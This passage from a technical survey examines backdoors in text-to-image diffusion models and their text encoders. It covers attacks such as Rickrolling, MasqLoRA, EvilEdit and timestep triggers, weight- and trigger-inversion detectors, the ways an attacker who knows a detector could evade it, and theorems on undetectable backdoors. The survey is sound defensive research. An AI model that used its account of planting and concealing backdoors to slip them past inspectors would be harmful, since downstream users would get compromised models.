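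The same group then used low-rank adapters to train fewer than 0.2% of the encoders' parameters, and the backdoors still worked about as well. Merging an adapter into an encoder can change every weight in a matrix, even though few parameters were trained. An inspector should therefore expect a low-rank change to whole matrices rather than a few altered weights.

### Damage to ordinary prompts

A backdoor in an encoder can also affect prompts without the trigger. In *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, Chen and Zhu (2026) used the Rickrolling attack to link a trigger to black-and-white pictures. The backdoored model then sometimes drew a colour picture when an ordinary prompt included "a black and white photo of a cat".

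They measured the damage by encoding the same prompt with the clean and the backdoored encoder:

$$\mathrm{SDS}(x) = 1 - \cos\big(f_{\text{clean}}(x),\, f_{\text{bd}}(x)\big)$$

Here $f_{\text{clean}}(x)$ and $f_{\text{bd}}(x)$ are the two embeddings of prompt $x$. This semantic drift score is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. For each style backdoor, Chen and Zhu compared 120 prompts related to the target with 120 similar prompts that used neutral words such as "photo". None of the prompts contained the trigger. On average, the related prompts drifted 9.43 times as much as the neutral ones for the black-and-white target and 3.17 times as much for a blurry style. When the target was a dog, the ratio was only 1.50.

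Their explanation is that the training has two competing aims, to pull triggered prompts towards the target's embedding and to keep clean prompts where they were. The target hardly moves, but the space around it stretches to make room. The drift near the target was also concentrated in a few directions, much like the low-rank changes that a repeated trigger leaves in a weight matrix.

Standard quality tests miss this damage because they average over captions on many subjects, and only a few of those captions concern the target. An inspector would have to check concepts individually, without knowing which one the attacker chose. Encoding thousands of words and styles takes little compute, so scanning them for the largest drift seems feasible.

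But the experiment doesn't establish how well such a scan would work, because it compared groups of prompts on backdoored encoders without comparing those encoders to harmlessly fine-tuned ones. An encoder fine-tuned on black-and-white photography would probably drift in the same area. The small ratio for the dog target also suggests that object backdoors would be harder to find than style backdoors.

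### Scanning an encoder for its trigger

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assimilation Matters*, tested model-level detection directly on text encoders. Their detector, AMDET, needs no knowledge of the trigger, the target or the training data. It relies on an effect that they call feature assimilation: when the trigger is present, the embeddings of all the tokens in a prompt become very similar. They measure this as the average similarity over all pairs of tokens,

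$$\mathrm{Sim}_X = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\cos(x_i, x_j)$$

where $x_1$ to $x_N$ are the encoder's outputs for the $N$ tokens. The value was typically around 0.8 for triggered prompts and lower for benign ones. In a clean encoder, most of the attention goes to the marker that opens every prompt. In a backdoored encoder, it shifts to the trigger, which then dominates the output of every other token.

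AMDET inserts an artificial embedding, rather than a real word, after the opening marker and adjusts it by gradient descent until it has the effects of a trigger. The embedding should make the tokens similar to each other and move the prompt far from its original meaning. It should also make the suspect encoder's output differ from that of a trusted encoder, called the anchor model. The anchor can be the official CLIP encoder or an earlier version from the same family.

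The search can also succeed on clean encoders. Wang and colleagues found such an embedding in OpenAI's official CLIP model, where it made Stable Diffusion draw nearly the same picture whatever the rest of the prompt described. To filter out these natural backdoor features, AMDET examines how the search's loss changes around the solution. The loss usually forms a smooth, symmetrical basin around a planted backdoor but is irregular around a natural one.

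The test used 1,800 backdoored and 1,800 benign encoders of three types. AMDET took about five and a half minutes per encoder and had an average F1 score of 89.9%. F1 combines the detection rate with precision, the share of alarms that are correct. On CLIP, AMDET detected 91.67% of encoders whose trigger led to a text target, with a precision of 87.30%. If this test had equal numbers of backdoored and benign encoders, the false-positive rate was about 13%. On SigLIP, AMDET raised no false alarms but detected only 79.67% of the backdoors with text targets.

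A hub with 1,000 clean CLIP encoders would therefore get about 130 false alarms, and perhaps many more. In another set of CLIP tests, apparently with the same settings, precision was only 75.65%, which would mean a false-positive rate of about 31%. The benign encoders had also all been fine-tuned on the same set of captions, so the results may not hold for the more varied files on a hub.

AMDET is still the most direct answer to Rickrolling, because it classifies each encoder as a whole. It is limited by its assumption that a backdoor has a fixed trigger that leads every prompt to the same target. A backdoor that changes only the style or swaps one object leaves much of the prompt's meaning intact, so it should cause less assimilation. That is a prediction, and so is any claim about how well AMDET works on T5-XXL, the third encoder in Stable Diffusion 3, which is not a CLIP-type model.

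### A clean checkpoint with a backdoored adapter

MasqLoRA puts the whole backdoor in an adapter, so scanning the checkpoint can't detect it. The adapter itself is easy to inspect, and TokenScanner flagged every MasqLoRA adapter in its test. Detection therefore fails when users scan the checkpoint but not every adapter they load.

File size is not a reliable sign of a backdoor. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, the MasqLoRA adapter for Stable Diffusion 1.5 had 28 million parameters and the benign adapter had 11 million. But a benign adapter can also be large if its creator chooses a high rank or trains the text encoder along with the U-Net.

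Lyu and colleagues suggest checking for sudden changes of meaning by measuring the similarity of two phrases, such as "car" and "cool car", first in the base model and then with the adapter loaded. A benign adapter should change the similarity slightly, while a backdoor that makes "cool car" produce cats should make it drop sharply. They observed this drop in both the text encoder and the U-Net.

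The proposed search would be kept short by testing common words related to the adapter's advertised subject, on the assumption that attackers prefer such words. That assumption fits the trigger "cool car" but not the Cyrillic letter used in Rickrolling. The illustration of the search covers only one trigger and includes no false-positive rate. An honest adapter that uses an everyday phrase to activate a new character would probably cause a similar drop.

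### A trigger in the time step

Huang, Son and Xiong (2026), in *Watch Your Step*, used the time step as the trigger, a method they call Shadow Timestep Embedding. A diffusion model normally receives time steps from 0 to 1,000, which a fixed formula of sines and cosines converts into a list of numbers called the time-step embedding. The formula also works for larger values, which ordinary use never reaches. Huang and colleagues trained a model to behave normally in the usual range and to produce different pictures when they added an offset to every time step.

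The similarity between the embeddings of time steps $t$ and $s$ depends only on the distance between them:

$$k(t,s) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\cos\big(\omega_i(t-s)\big)$$

where $\omega_1$ to $\omega_m$ are the frequencies of the sines and cosines. The similarity is 1 for identical time steps, but it stayed around 0.1 for steps at least 1,000 apart. The network can therefore treat the two ranges as almost unrelated inputs. On CIFAR-10, the target appeared in 99.2% of the pictures made with shifted time steps and in 0.2% of those made with normal ones.

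This attack needs both the hidden pictures encoded in the network's weights and an offset supplied by the surrounding code. Weight inspection misses the offset because it doesn't examine that code. The backdoor never activates if a user loads the checkpoint in trusted code.

Huang and colleagues state that the model's weights show no abnormalities, but their reported experiments measure image quality and attack success, not the weights. They apparently trained their small models from scratch, so there are no base weights to subtract. If an attacker fine-tuned an existing model in this way, the weight difference would probably be large, because the model would have to learn a second set of pictures. Nothing in that difference would correspond to a particular word or phrase, so a vocabulary scan should find no trigger.

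The paper suggests comparing the time step that the sampler issues with the one that the network receives, since a constant gap would reveal the offset. Another possible check is to run the network with time steps beyond the normal range. In Huang and colleagues' control models, time-step ranges without their own data set produced only noise, so a recognisable picture there would be suspicious. This check is untested as a detector, and the inspector would have to try many offsets.

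### Backdoors written by direct editing

EvilEdit writes its backdoor directly into the cross-attention matrices, so it leaves no accumulated gradient updates to find. *REDEditing* (2025) describes EvilEdit as the first attack to use model editing on a text-to-image model, and presents a later model-editing attack.

But an edit still has to change the weights. Suppose the attacker wants the trigger's embedding $c$ to produce the key that the target's embedding $c^*$ produces in the base model. The weight difference must then satisfy

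$$\Delta W\,c \approx W(c^* - c), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \sigma_1(\Delta W) \gtrsim \frac{\lVert W(c^*-c)\rVert}{\lVert c\rVert}$$

where $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value, the most that the change can stretch any input. If the trigger's embedding has length 10 and its key has to move by 2, the largest singular value must be at least 0.2. The bound is the same for an edit and for a training run that modifies only this matrix. An edit can stay close to the minimum, while training usually makes other changes along the way, so an edited model will probably have a smaller total weight difference. TokenScanner's near-perfect results on EvilEdit prompts fit this account.

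STEDF's high score on EvilEdit is harder to interpret. Because the score is a share of prompts, the measurements across time steps must have contributed to it. The weight feature may also respond to any concentrated change. In that case, enrichment would cover more attacks than the definition in *STEDiff* suggests, but it would also respond to benign edits.

Researchers have also edited the matrices that EvilEdit changes for legitimate purposes, such as altering concepts and styles. A useful experiment would test whether STEDF can separate EvilEdit checkpoints from legitimately edited ones without any triggered prompts. If it could, its weight feature would be detecting more than whether a model had been edited.

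SemBD lies between editing and training. In *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) change only the key and value matrices, but through repeated updates with Adam. Some accumulation should therefore occur, though they don't measure it. The trigger is a meaning instead of a word, defined by a particular combination of subject, action, object and scene. For example, many different wordings of a prompt about a child flying a kite on a beach could activate such a backdoor.

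The SemBD attack succeeded in every test and reduced the detection rates of T2IShield, UFID and NaviT2I to between 2% and 25.8%. All three detectors examine prompts, so these results don't show whether the weights would reveal the backdoor. The attack's design suggests that a vocabulary scan would have difficulty finding it, because the training also includes fragments of the trigger sentence and keeps the model's response to them normal. Individual trigger words such as "kite" and "beach" should therefore produce almost no response from the weight difference.

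An inspector could scan whole captions instead of single tokens by encoding a large collection of them and ranking them by $\lVert\Delta W\,c\rVert$. This needs a text encoder and some matrix multiplications, but no image generation. It would work only if the collection contained a caption close enough to the hidden meaning, but nobody can list every combination of subject, action, object and scene. The size and concentration of the weight difference can be measured without finding the right caption, but legitimate personalisation often changes the same matrices, so these measures may not distinguish it from a backdoor.

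### A small change in a large model

A backdoor can also fit into a small part of the network, which matters to a detector that averages over all the weights. The attack in *BadBlocks* trains only 1.7% of the parameters. Suppose a backdoor moves 1.7% of the weights by 0.001 each and leaves the rest alone. The average change over the whole model is

$$0.017 \times 0.001 = 0.000017$$

Averaged across the whole model, a harmless fine-tune that moves every weight by 0.0001 produces a change almost six times as large as the backdoor's, so a detector that flagged large averages would choose the wrong model. Within the affected block, however, the backdoor moves the weights ten times as far as the harmless fine-tune does.

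The result depends on the kind of average. Squaring the changes before averaging them, and then taking the square root, gives more weight to large ones:

$$\sqrt{0.017 \times 0.001^2} \approx 0.00013$$

The harmless fine-tune still scores 0.0001, so the backdoored model now scores slightly higher. The maximum change would differ between the two models by a factor of ten, but a single unusual weight in a clean model could also raise it.

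Measuring each tensor separately avoids the dilution but gives the detector more chances to be wrong. Imagine a network with 500 tensors and a threshold that a clean tensor exceeds once in 1,000 cases. If the tensors behave independently, the chance of at least one false alarm in a clean model is

$$1 - 0.999^{500} \approx 39\%$$

Lowering the rate to one in 10,000 per tensor reduces this to about 5%, but the detector then needs a stronger signal. Fine-tuning also changes some layers more than others. In the hobbyists' models that Gal and colleagues examined, cross-attention layers changed more than five times as much, relative to their size, as the layers outside attention. A tenfold difference between blocks is therefore less unusual than it would be if fine-tuning changed every layer evenly. The fairest comparison is with the same tensor in clean models whose makers trained the same layers.

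### No trusted base model

Without a base model, an inspector can't compute the weight difference, and many of the remedies above fail too. Chen and Zhu's drift score needs the clean encoder, and Lyu and colleagues' phrase comparison needs the base model. When Wang and colleagues removed the anchor model from AMDET's search, the detection rate on CLIP fell from 97.33% to 0%. The search probably settled on embeddings that the later checks rejected as natural features.

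No comparable measurement exists for STEDF. In Zhong and Raghunathan's tests on language models, decomposing the finished weights worked perfectly on some models and barely better than chance on others.

A compromised base model is worse than a missing one, because the inspector gets a reassuring answer. Let $B$ be the change that a backdoor made to a clean model and $F$ the change from later honest fine-tuning. If the supposed base already contains the backdoor, then

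$$\Delta W = (W_{\text{clean}} + B + F) - (W_{\text{clean}} + B) = F$$

If the reference model contains the same backdoor as the suspect model, subtracting one set of weights from the other cancels the backdoor out. If someone has removed the backdoor from the suspect model but not from the reference, the difference contains $-B$, where $B$ is the weight change that the backdoor introduced, and the inspector may flag the repaired model.

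The practical defence is to get the base model from its original publisher and check the file's cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If the publisher's file is in doubt, the inspector can also compare against an older version of the same model, though the publisher's honest training between versions will add to the difference. An uploader may also name the wrong base by mistake. The inspector can then subtract the weights of several candidates in turn and keep the one that leaves the smallest difference, since fine-tuning usually changes the weights much less than training a new model does.

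If no candidate fits, the inspector can use methods that need only the suspect model. Channel Lipschitz pruning examines the model's weights, but there is little evidence that it works outside image classifiers. *Backdoor Sentinel* compares the model's noise predictions at neighbouring time steps, which requires running the model.

### Fine-tuning, merging and quantisation

Many files on a hub have been modified by several people. Someone may have fine-tuned a backdoored model, merged it with another or compressed it without knowing about the backdoor. There is little evidence on how these steps affect the trace a backdoor leaves in a diffusion model's weights, so most of what follows is a prediction.

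Further fine-tuning adds its own changes to the weight difference. Suppose a backdoor moved the weights of one block by 0.001, and a later user moves every weight in the model by another 0.001 in a random direction. The typical change in the affected block is now

$$\sqrt{0.001^2 + 0.001^2} \approx 0.0014$$

against 0.001 elsewhere. Before the second fine-tune, all the other blocks showed a difference of exactly zero. Afterwards the affected block barely stands out, even though the backdoor may still work. Zhai and colleagues' corner-patch backdoor survived 10,000 steps of clean training.

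A statistic that looks for a common direction should hold up better. If the backdoor's changes form a rank-one pattern in a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, their singular value is $0.001 \times 1{,}000 = 1$. Random changes of the same size have a largest singular value of only about

$$2 \times 0.001 \times \sqrt{1{,}000} \approx 0.06$$

The backdoor's direction is therefore about 16 times as strong, although the individual weights look almost alike. But fine-tuning without a backdoor isn't random, and it can also add strong directions. If the uploader names the intermediate model, the inspector can subtract each version from the next and examine each set of changes separately.

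Merging a backdoored model with a clean one weakens the trace because it multiplies the backdoor's weight changes by the backdoored model's share. An equal average halves those changes and adds half of the clean model's own. The attack may also succeed less often, but not necessarily to the same degree.

Lyu and colleagues found that loading four MasqLoRA object modules at once, instead of one, lowered the attack's success rate from 99.8% to 91.6%. For style modules, the rate fell from 81.4% to 65.5%. All the modules contained backdoors, so the test doesn't show how four harmless adapters would affect a single backdoored one.

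The weight difference of a merged checkpoint is the sum of the adapters' changes. Four rank-16 adapters can produce a combined change of rank 64, which a detector with a threshold for rank 16 may misjudge. Inspecting each adapter before merging avoids the problem, but someone who has only the merged file can't recover the original adapters with certainty, because many different sets of adapters have the same sum.

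Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits by rounding it to the nearest of a fixed set of values. Suppose the weights range from −0.128 to 0.128. With 8 bits, the allowed values are 0.001 apart and the typical rounding error is about 0.0003. A change of 0.001 is still visible, but a change of 0.0001 mostly disappears. With 4 bits, the values are 0.016 apart and the typical error is about 0.0046, several times larger than the backdoor's change to any one weight.

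Even then, a rank-one pattern could survive. Independent rounding errors of 0.0046 in the same matrix have a largest singular value of about 0.29, well below the backdoor's value of 1. This calculation assumes that the errors are independent and that all the weights share the same spacing, but many formats set the spacing separately for small groups of weights. An inspector can reduce the problem by asking for the full-precision file. Quantising the trusted base in the same way also helps, because an unchanged weight then rounds to the same value in both files.

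### From U-Nets to diffusion transformers

Most of the evidence on diffusion models comes from U-Nets, and a threshold set on them may fail on a diffusion transformer because some statistics, such as one block's share of the total change, depend on the number of blocks. If all blocks change equally, each block's share is 1% in a model with 100 blocks and 4% in a model with 25. A threshold of 3% would flag no blocks in the first model and every block in the second, although the change isn't concentrated in either.

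EvilEdit and REDEditing edit cross-attention layers, which Stable Diffusion 3.5 doesn't have as separate layers. A similar attack on this model would have to change something else, so its trace could appear in other layers.

Measurements are available only for prompt detectors other than STEDF. On PixArt-α, Li and colleagues found an accuracy of 92.3% for NDDL, 85.5% for NaviT2I and 52.5% for UFID. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, they applied NDDL to the shared attention layers instead of cross-attention and retrained it on that model's normal behaviour, but it still scored lower than on U-Nets.

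To adapt a weight-based detector to a new architecture, its developers would also have to choose equivalent layers, collect backdoor-free fine-tunes of that architecture and set the threshold again.

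## Can an attacker who knows the detector hide from it?

Some attacks weaken a detector's signal by accident. Rickrolling doesn't change the U-Net's weights because it puts its backdoor in the text encoder, and STEBA restricts its training to save time and memory. An attacker who knows the detector can deliberately adjust the backdoor until the detector doesn't flag it.

A test on existing attacks can't measure this danger. It gives a detector's performance on attacks that the tester collected, whereas a real attacker picks whichever attack works best. The figure that matters for security is the worst case,

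$$D_{\text{worst}} = \min_{a:\ \mathrm{ASR}(a)\,\ge\, s} D(a)$$

where $D(a)$ is the detection rate against attack $a$, $\mathrm{ASR}(a)$ is that attack's success rate and $s$ is the lowest success rate the attacker would accept. Suppose a detector catches 99% of the files made with each of nine attacks and 10% of those made with a tenth. Its average detection rate is 90.1%, but an attacker who knows these results will use the tenth attack, and the detector will then catch one file in ten.

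The minimum also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, so testing against published attacks cannot establish it. The best substitute is an adaptive evaluation, in which testers who know the detector's formula and threshold optimise a backdoor to evade it while keeping the trigger effective. They should also report how much the evasion weakened the backdoor. A detector is still of some use if evading it lowers the attack's success rate from 99% to 40%.

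The abstract of *STEDiff* mentions no adaptive evaluation of STEDF, and Li and colleagues compared detectors on five existing attacks, none of which was optimised against STEDF. Its 89.3% accuracy on STEBA therefore doesn't measure how well it would detect an attack designed to evade it. The abstract links to public code, and if that code includes the detector, attackers can run it on their own files before uploading them. Even if misses were random, a detector with a 99.8% detection rate would miss one backdoored file in 500, and an attacker with a private copy could find out which one.

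*TED-LaST* (2025) strengthens a detector called Topological Evolution Dynamics, which was vulnerable to adaptive attacks that distorted the internal representations it relied on. A detector that passes an adaptive test may still fail against later attacks. *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation* (Zhai, 2025) reports that the prompt detector NaviT2I stays effective under potential adaptive attacks, but the later SemBD attack cut its detection rate to 25.8% or less.

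Xu, Koffas and colleagues tested a backdoor designed to survive defences that change a model's weights. In a CIFAR-10 classifier, its average success rate was 91.7% across four pruning defences and 93.4% across five fine-tuning defences, compared with 33.9% and 29.8% for the standard BadNets attack. Like the group's other pruning results, these figures measure whether the defences remove a backdoor, not whether they detect one.

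### Backdoors that no efficient detector can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under certain assumptions, some backdoors can defeat every possible detector, including those nobody has designed yet. In their example, a bank pays a dishonest company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering it very slightly.

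They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored classifier from one that honest training would have produced. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem. For every efficient detector $A$, the definition requires

$$\big|\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[A(h)=1]\big| \le \mathrm{negl}(n)$$

where $\tilde h$ is a backdoored classifier, $h$ is an honest one and an output of 1 means that the detector raises an alarm. The security parameter $n$ plays the role of key length in encryption, and $\mathrm{negl}(n)$ is a quantity that shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in $n$. The two probabilities are the detection rate and the false-positive rate. A detector facing such a backdoor therefore flags bad models hardly more often than good ones, and its AUROC stays close to 0.5 whatever statistic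 it uses.

The results that Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues could prove depend on the inspector's access. An inspector with black-box access can only submit inputs and observe outputs. They proved that if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), every training procedure has a backdoored counterpart that no efficient black-box inspector can recognise. The existence of one-way functions is unproved, but most of modern cryptography assumes it.

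This theorem also guarantees that without the key, no efficient procedure can find any input on which the backdoored classifier and the original disagree, even with access to the weights. It doesn't guarantee that the weights look normal, so inspecting them might reveal that someone has added something to the network, although no efficient search could reconstruct a trigger.

With white-box access, the inspector can see the entire model, including its weights. The proof for this case covers only two kinds of small network, both with a single hidden layer whose weights come from a random number generator. For the first kind, called random Fourier features, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case. Post-quantum cryptography also relies on such problems being hard. For the second kind, the proof assumes that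 nobody can efficiently find a large, fully connected group hidden in a random network of links. In both cases, the attacker runs the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues describe the white-box result as a proof of concept. They leave open whether the backdoor would survive the many steps of gradient descent that practical networks go through after starting from random weights. They also suspect that a backdoor planted by poisoning the training data would probably be detectable, because earlier statistical defences can pick out the traces of poisoning.

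However, further training can't be relied on to remove every backdoor. The same paper proves that any neural network can be converted into one of similar size that computes exactly the same function and doesn't change at all under gradient descent, whatever the loss. An inspector could spot such a network by running one ordinary training step and seeing that no weight had changed, which shouldn't happen with a normal Stable Diffusion checkpoint.

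*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended white-box undetectability to networks trained by any method, provided the honest developer also obfuscates the finished network, meaning rewrites it so that it computes the same function but nobody can understand how. A company might do this to protect its trade secrets or training data. The proof requires one-way functions and a strong form of obfuscation, under which no efficient algorithm can tell apart the obfuscated versions of two equally large programs that compute the same function. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions "purely theoretical" and leave practical versions to future work.

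### When a defender can win

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives the defender the easier task of input-level detection and sets it up as a game. The attacker chooses a class of inputs and an original function $f$, and one input $x^*$ is drawn at random as the trigger. The attacker then replaces $f$ with a function $f^*$, which must differ from $f$ on $x^*$ and may differ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all inputs. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and must decide which pair it received.

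A defender with unlimited computing power can win this game with a probability of at most

$$\max\!\left(\tfrac12,\; 1-\Theta(\mathrm{VC}\cdot\varepsilon)\right)$$

where VC, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible the class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible combination of yes and no. The symbol $\Theta$ hides a constant. If that constant were 1 and the VC dimension 1,000, a backdoor affecting one input in a million would escape the defender only 0.1% of the time, while one affecting an input in a thousand would reduce the defender to guessing.

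A rarer trigger is easier to catch. The defender learns from the suspect function's outputs on random inputs to predict what the original function would have output on the input being checked. If the backdoor affects very few inputs, the random samples almost never include one, so the backdoor doesn't distort the prediction, and the wrong output on the trigger differs from the predicted one.

The result changes when computing power is limited. Christiano and colleagues prove that any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn also has an efficient defence. But under cryptographic assumptions, the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which is broad enough to include programs whose workings are hidden, has no efficient defence. If those assumptions hold, no efficient method can protect every possible network, though one might still protect the networks that ordinary training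 produces.

If the game didn't choose the trigger at random, the original and backdoored functions would be interchangeable and no defence could work. Real attackers choose their own triggers, such as a Cyrillic letter, so the positive results don't carry over directly. The results also don't help with model-level detection. Christiano and colleagues chose to study inputs because the 2022 theorems had shown that recognising a backdoored model can be impossible.

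Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attacks in which the rule that defines a trigger reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned training examples. If the attack works, the model has learned the rule from those examples, so a defender with equally many labelled examples could learn it by running the same training. An attacker therefore can't use poisoning to plant a rule that is too hard for anyone else to learn.

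Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each attack used 10,000 trigger examples, and the attacker kept part of the rule secret. When the rule was easy to learn, the backdoored models recognised new triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models reached 85% to 93%. When the rule was hard to learn, both sets of models scored within two percentage points of chance.

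The theorem is about reconstructing the trigger rule, not deciding whether a file has a backdoor, and it assumes that the defender has examples of triggered inputs. Someone who has just downloaded a checkpoint has none. In one experiment, Kaneko replaced these examples with inputs proposed by a trigger-search method and labelled by the backdoored model's own behaviour. For triggers made of one or two strings, this worked about as well as using the true labels. For three to eight strings, it took roughly three times as many examples. When ten strings had to appear together, most runs failed. The theorem doesn't cover EvilEdit, which writes its backdoor directly into the weights.

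### Applying the theorems to a fine-tuned diffusion model

None of these theorems is about diffusion models, and the white-box proofs rely on a kind of control that attackers often don't have over these models. Someone who fine-tunes Stable Diffusion starts from public weights, so they can't hide a backdoor in the random initialisation. They also couldn't easily pass off an obfuscated network as an ordinary fine-tune, because its weights would presumably no longer correspond to those of the base model.

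An inspector who has the honest base model can subtract its weights from those of the uploaded model and see every change. If the uploader claims that the file is an exact copy, a single altered weight disproves the claim, and no cryptographic assumption helps the attacker. If the uploader says that they fine-tuned the model, the inspector must still distinguish malicious changes from honest ones.

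There is a simple limit on how well anyone can do this. Let $P$ be the distribution of weight differences that an attacker produces and $Q$ the distribution that honest users produce. For any detector, however much computing power it has,

$$\text{detection rate} - \text{false-positive rate} \le \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to the same set of outcomes. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If an attacker reduced it to 0.1, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate could catch at most 11% of that attacker's files.

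The attacker can't shrink this distance at will, because the trigger won't work if the weight change is too weak. However, benign personalisation may need an equally strong change. No theorem establishes how small an attacker can make the distance for a diffusion model. The minimum could be close to 0 or close to 1, and adaptive experiments are the obvious way to measure it.

The inspector can also make hiding harder by comparing a model with one declared training run instead of with all the fine-tunes on a hub. Those fine-tunes change their base models in widely varying ways, which makes a backdoor easier to hide. A run with known images, code and random seed produces nearly the same weights each time, so the inspector could repeat it and compare the results, allowing for small numerical differences between machines. Somebody would still have to check the declared images and captions, since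 they could contain the poison.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues discuss a formal version of this, in which the trainer proves mathematically that it ran the agreed algorithm. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training. The client must also supply or certify the random numbers, because the white-box attacks tamper only with these. The approach suits a client who specifies the whole procedure and only rents the computing power. It is much harder to apply when the trainer also provides the expertise, which is the usual reason for downloading someone else's model.

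### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proposes removing backdoors without first detecting them. The paper compares this to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

The idea comes from work in the 1980s on correcting faulty programs without learning which inputs they fail on. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo $n$, as on a clock face, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To find $x+y$, the user picks a random number $u$, runs the program to compute $x+u$ and $y-u$, and then runs it again to add the two results, which cancels out $u$. Each of the three additions fails at most about 15% of the time, so the final answer is wrong at most about 45% of the time. Repeating this with fresh random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very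 unlikely, even if the program always fails on $x+y$ itself.

Like this program, a backdoored model is accurate on most inputs and wrong on a few, which the attacker chose. The method runs the model on random inputs related to the one of interest and computes the answer from the outputs, without needing access to the weights. The aim is to get essentially the same result as a clean model would give.

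The suspect model must be accurate on average, which the user can check with a modest number of labelled examples. The correct answers must also follow a simple pattern of a known kind, which the user generally has to assume. The proofs cover patterns close to a linear function, a polynomial or a "Fourier-heavy" function, a type that includes shallow decision trees. They also require the inputs to follow a known distribution, such as a uniform one.

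Even in the linear case, the basic method can guarantee an answer within $\delta$ of the clean one only if the model is usually accurate to within $\delta/20n$, where $n$ is the number of numbers in the input. With 10,000 numbers, the model has to be 200,000 times as accurate as the answer the user wants. A refined version reduces this factor if the noise in the true labels is harmless. For polynomials of degree $d$, the factor grows roughly as $(nd^2)^d$, which is more than a billion for 10,000 numbers and degree 2.

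A diffusion model meets neither condition in any obvious way. A prompt has many acceptable pictures, so "accurate on average" has no agreed meaning, and nobody has a simple formula relating prompts to pictures. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques might one day work on real models.

A related defence, randomised smoothing, averages a model's answers over many slightly noisy copies of the input. The 2022 paper proves that this neutralises backdoors whose triggers are small compared with the noise, provided that the correct answers also vary smoothly. An attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger. The 2024 paper adds that an attacker can corrupt the model's answers on a whole neighbourhood of inputs, so that averaging over it returns the attacker's answer.

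When a fine-tuned diffusion model has a trusted base, a cruder defence is to discard the uploader's weights and repeat the fine-tuning on trusted pictures, which removes a backdoor without having to look for it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues set aside retraining because a useful defence should need far fewer resources than training a model from scratch. That objection is weaker here, since the base model already exists and personalising it can take as few as four photographs. A user without suitable pictures could try generating some with the suspect model, using ordinary prompts, and training the base on those. This is untested, and a trigger as ordinary as "cool car" could appear in the prompts by chance and transfer the backdoor to the new model.

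## What does running the model reveal that the weights do not?

A weight difference shows where an uploader changed a model, but seldom why. Running the model can show the purpose, because an active backdoor produces a picture the inspector can look at. But the inspector doesn't have the trigger. Trigger inversion searches for an input that makes the model behave as if it had received the trigger. Input monitoring looks for triggers in the inputs the model receives during use.

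### Searching for a trigger

Trigger inversion keeps the weights fixed and trains the input. The inspector starts from a random pattern, measures how much the model's behaviour differs from a triggered run, and adjusts the pattern by gradient descent to reduce the difference. The inspector then judges the model by the recovered pattern or the images it produces. Since a diffusion model has no short list of possible targets to try, the search needs a regularity that holds for any target.

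An, Chou and colleagues (2023), in *Elijah*, built the first detector of this kind for diffusion models. They considered backdoors whose trigger is a pattern in the starting noise, such as a white square in one corner. Three attacks work this way: BadDiffusion, VillanDiffusion and TrojDiff, whose target can be a whole class of images. Ordinary starting noise averages zero at every pixel, while noise with a trigger $r$ added averages $r$. The attacks train the network to pass this shift on from step to step while the target emerges. A candidate trigger $\tau$ should therefore satisfy

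$$\mathbb{E}\left[M(x_t+\lambda_t\tau,\,t)\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[M(x_t,\,t)\right]=\lambda_{t-1}\tau$$

where $M$ is the network's output, $x_t$ is the half-finished image in an ordinary run and $\lambda_t$ is the size of the shift at step $t$.

Checking every step would mean running the sampler again for each adjustment, so Elijah uses only the first one, where the input is pure noise. The network's predictions on clean noise average about zero there, so the second term disappears and the search minimises

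$$\mathrm{Loss}(\tau)=\left\lVert\,\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\left[M(\epsilon+\tau,\,T)\right]-\lambda\tau\,\right\rVert$$

For the most common type of model, An and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5, so if the trigger adds 2 to a pixel, the network's average prediction there should be about 1.

A low loss is weak evidence of a backdoor, because a pattern of zeros also satisfies this equation and the search will return some pattern even from a clean model. Elijah therefore adds the recovered pattern to many random noises, generates an image from each and computes the average distance between pairs of images. This distance should be small for a backdoored model, which produces nearly the same picture every time. A clean model produces varied pictures, usually of poor quality, because it never learned to handle shifted noise. Elijah also measures how noisy the images look. If the inspector has models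 backdoored with another attack, a small classifier combines the two measures. Otherwise, the inspector uses clean models to set thresholds at a chosen false-positive rate, such as 5%.

An and colleagues tested Elijah on 151 clean and 296 backdoored models, and its detection accuracy was between 98% and 100% for every attack. The models produced either 32-by-32-pixel pictures or 256-by-256-pixel faces, and none took a text prompt. An and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack that added Elijah's backdoor-removal objective to the attacker's training, but the backdoor failed to form. That result covers only one way of adapting, and later attackers changed the trigger instead.

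### What the later methods changed

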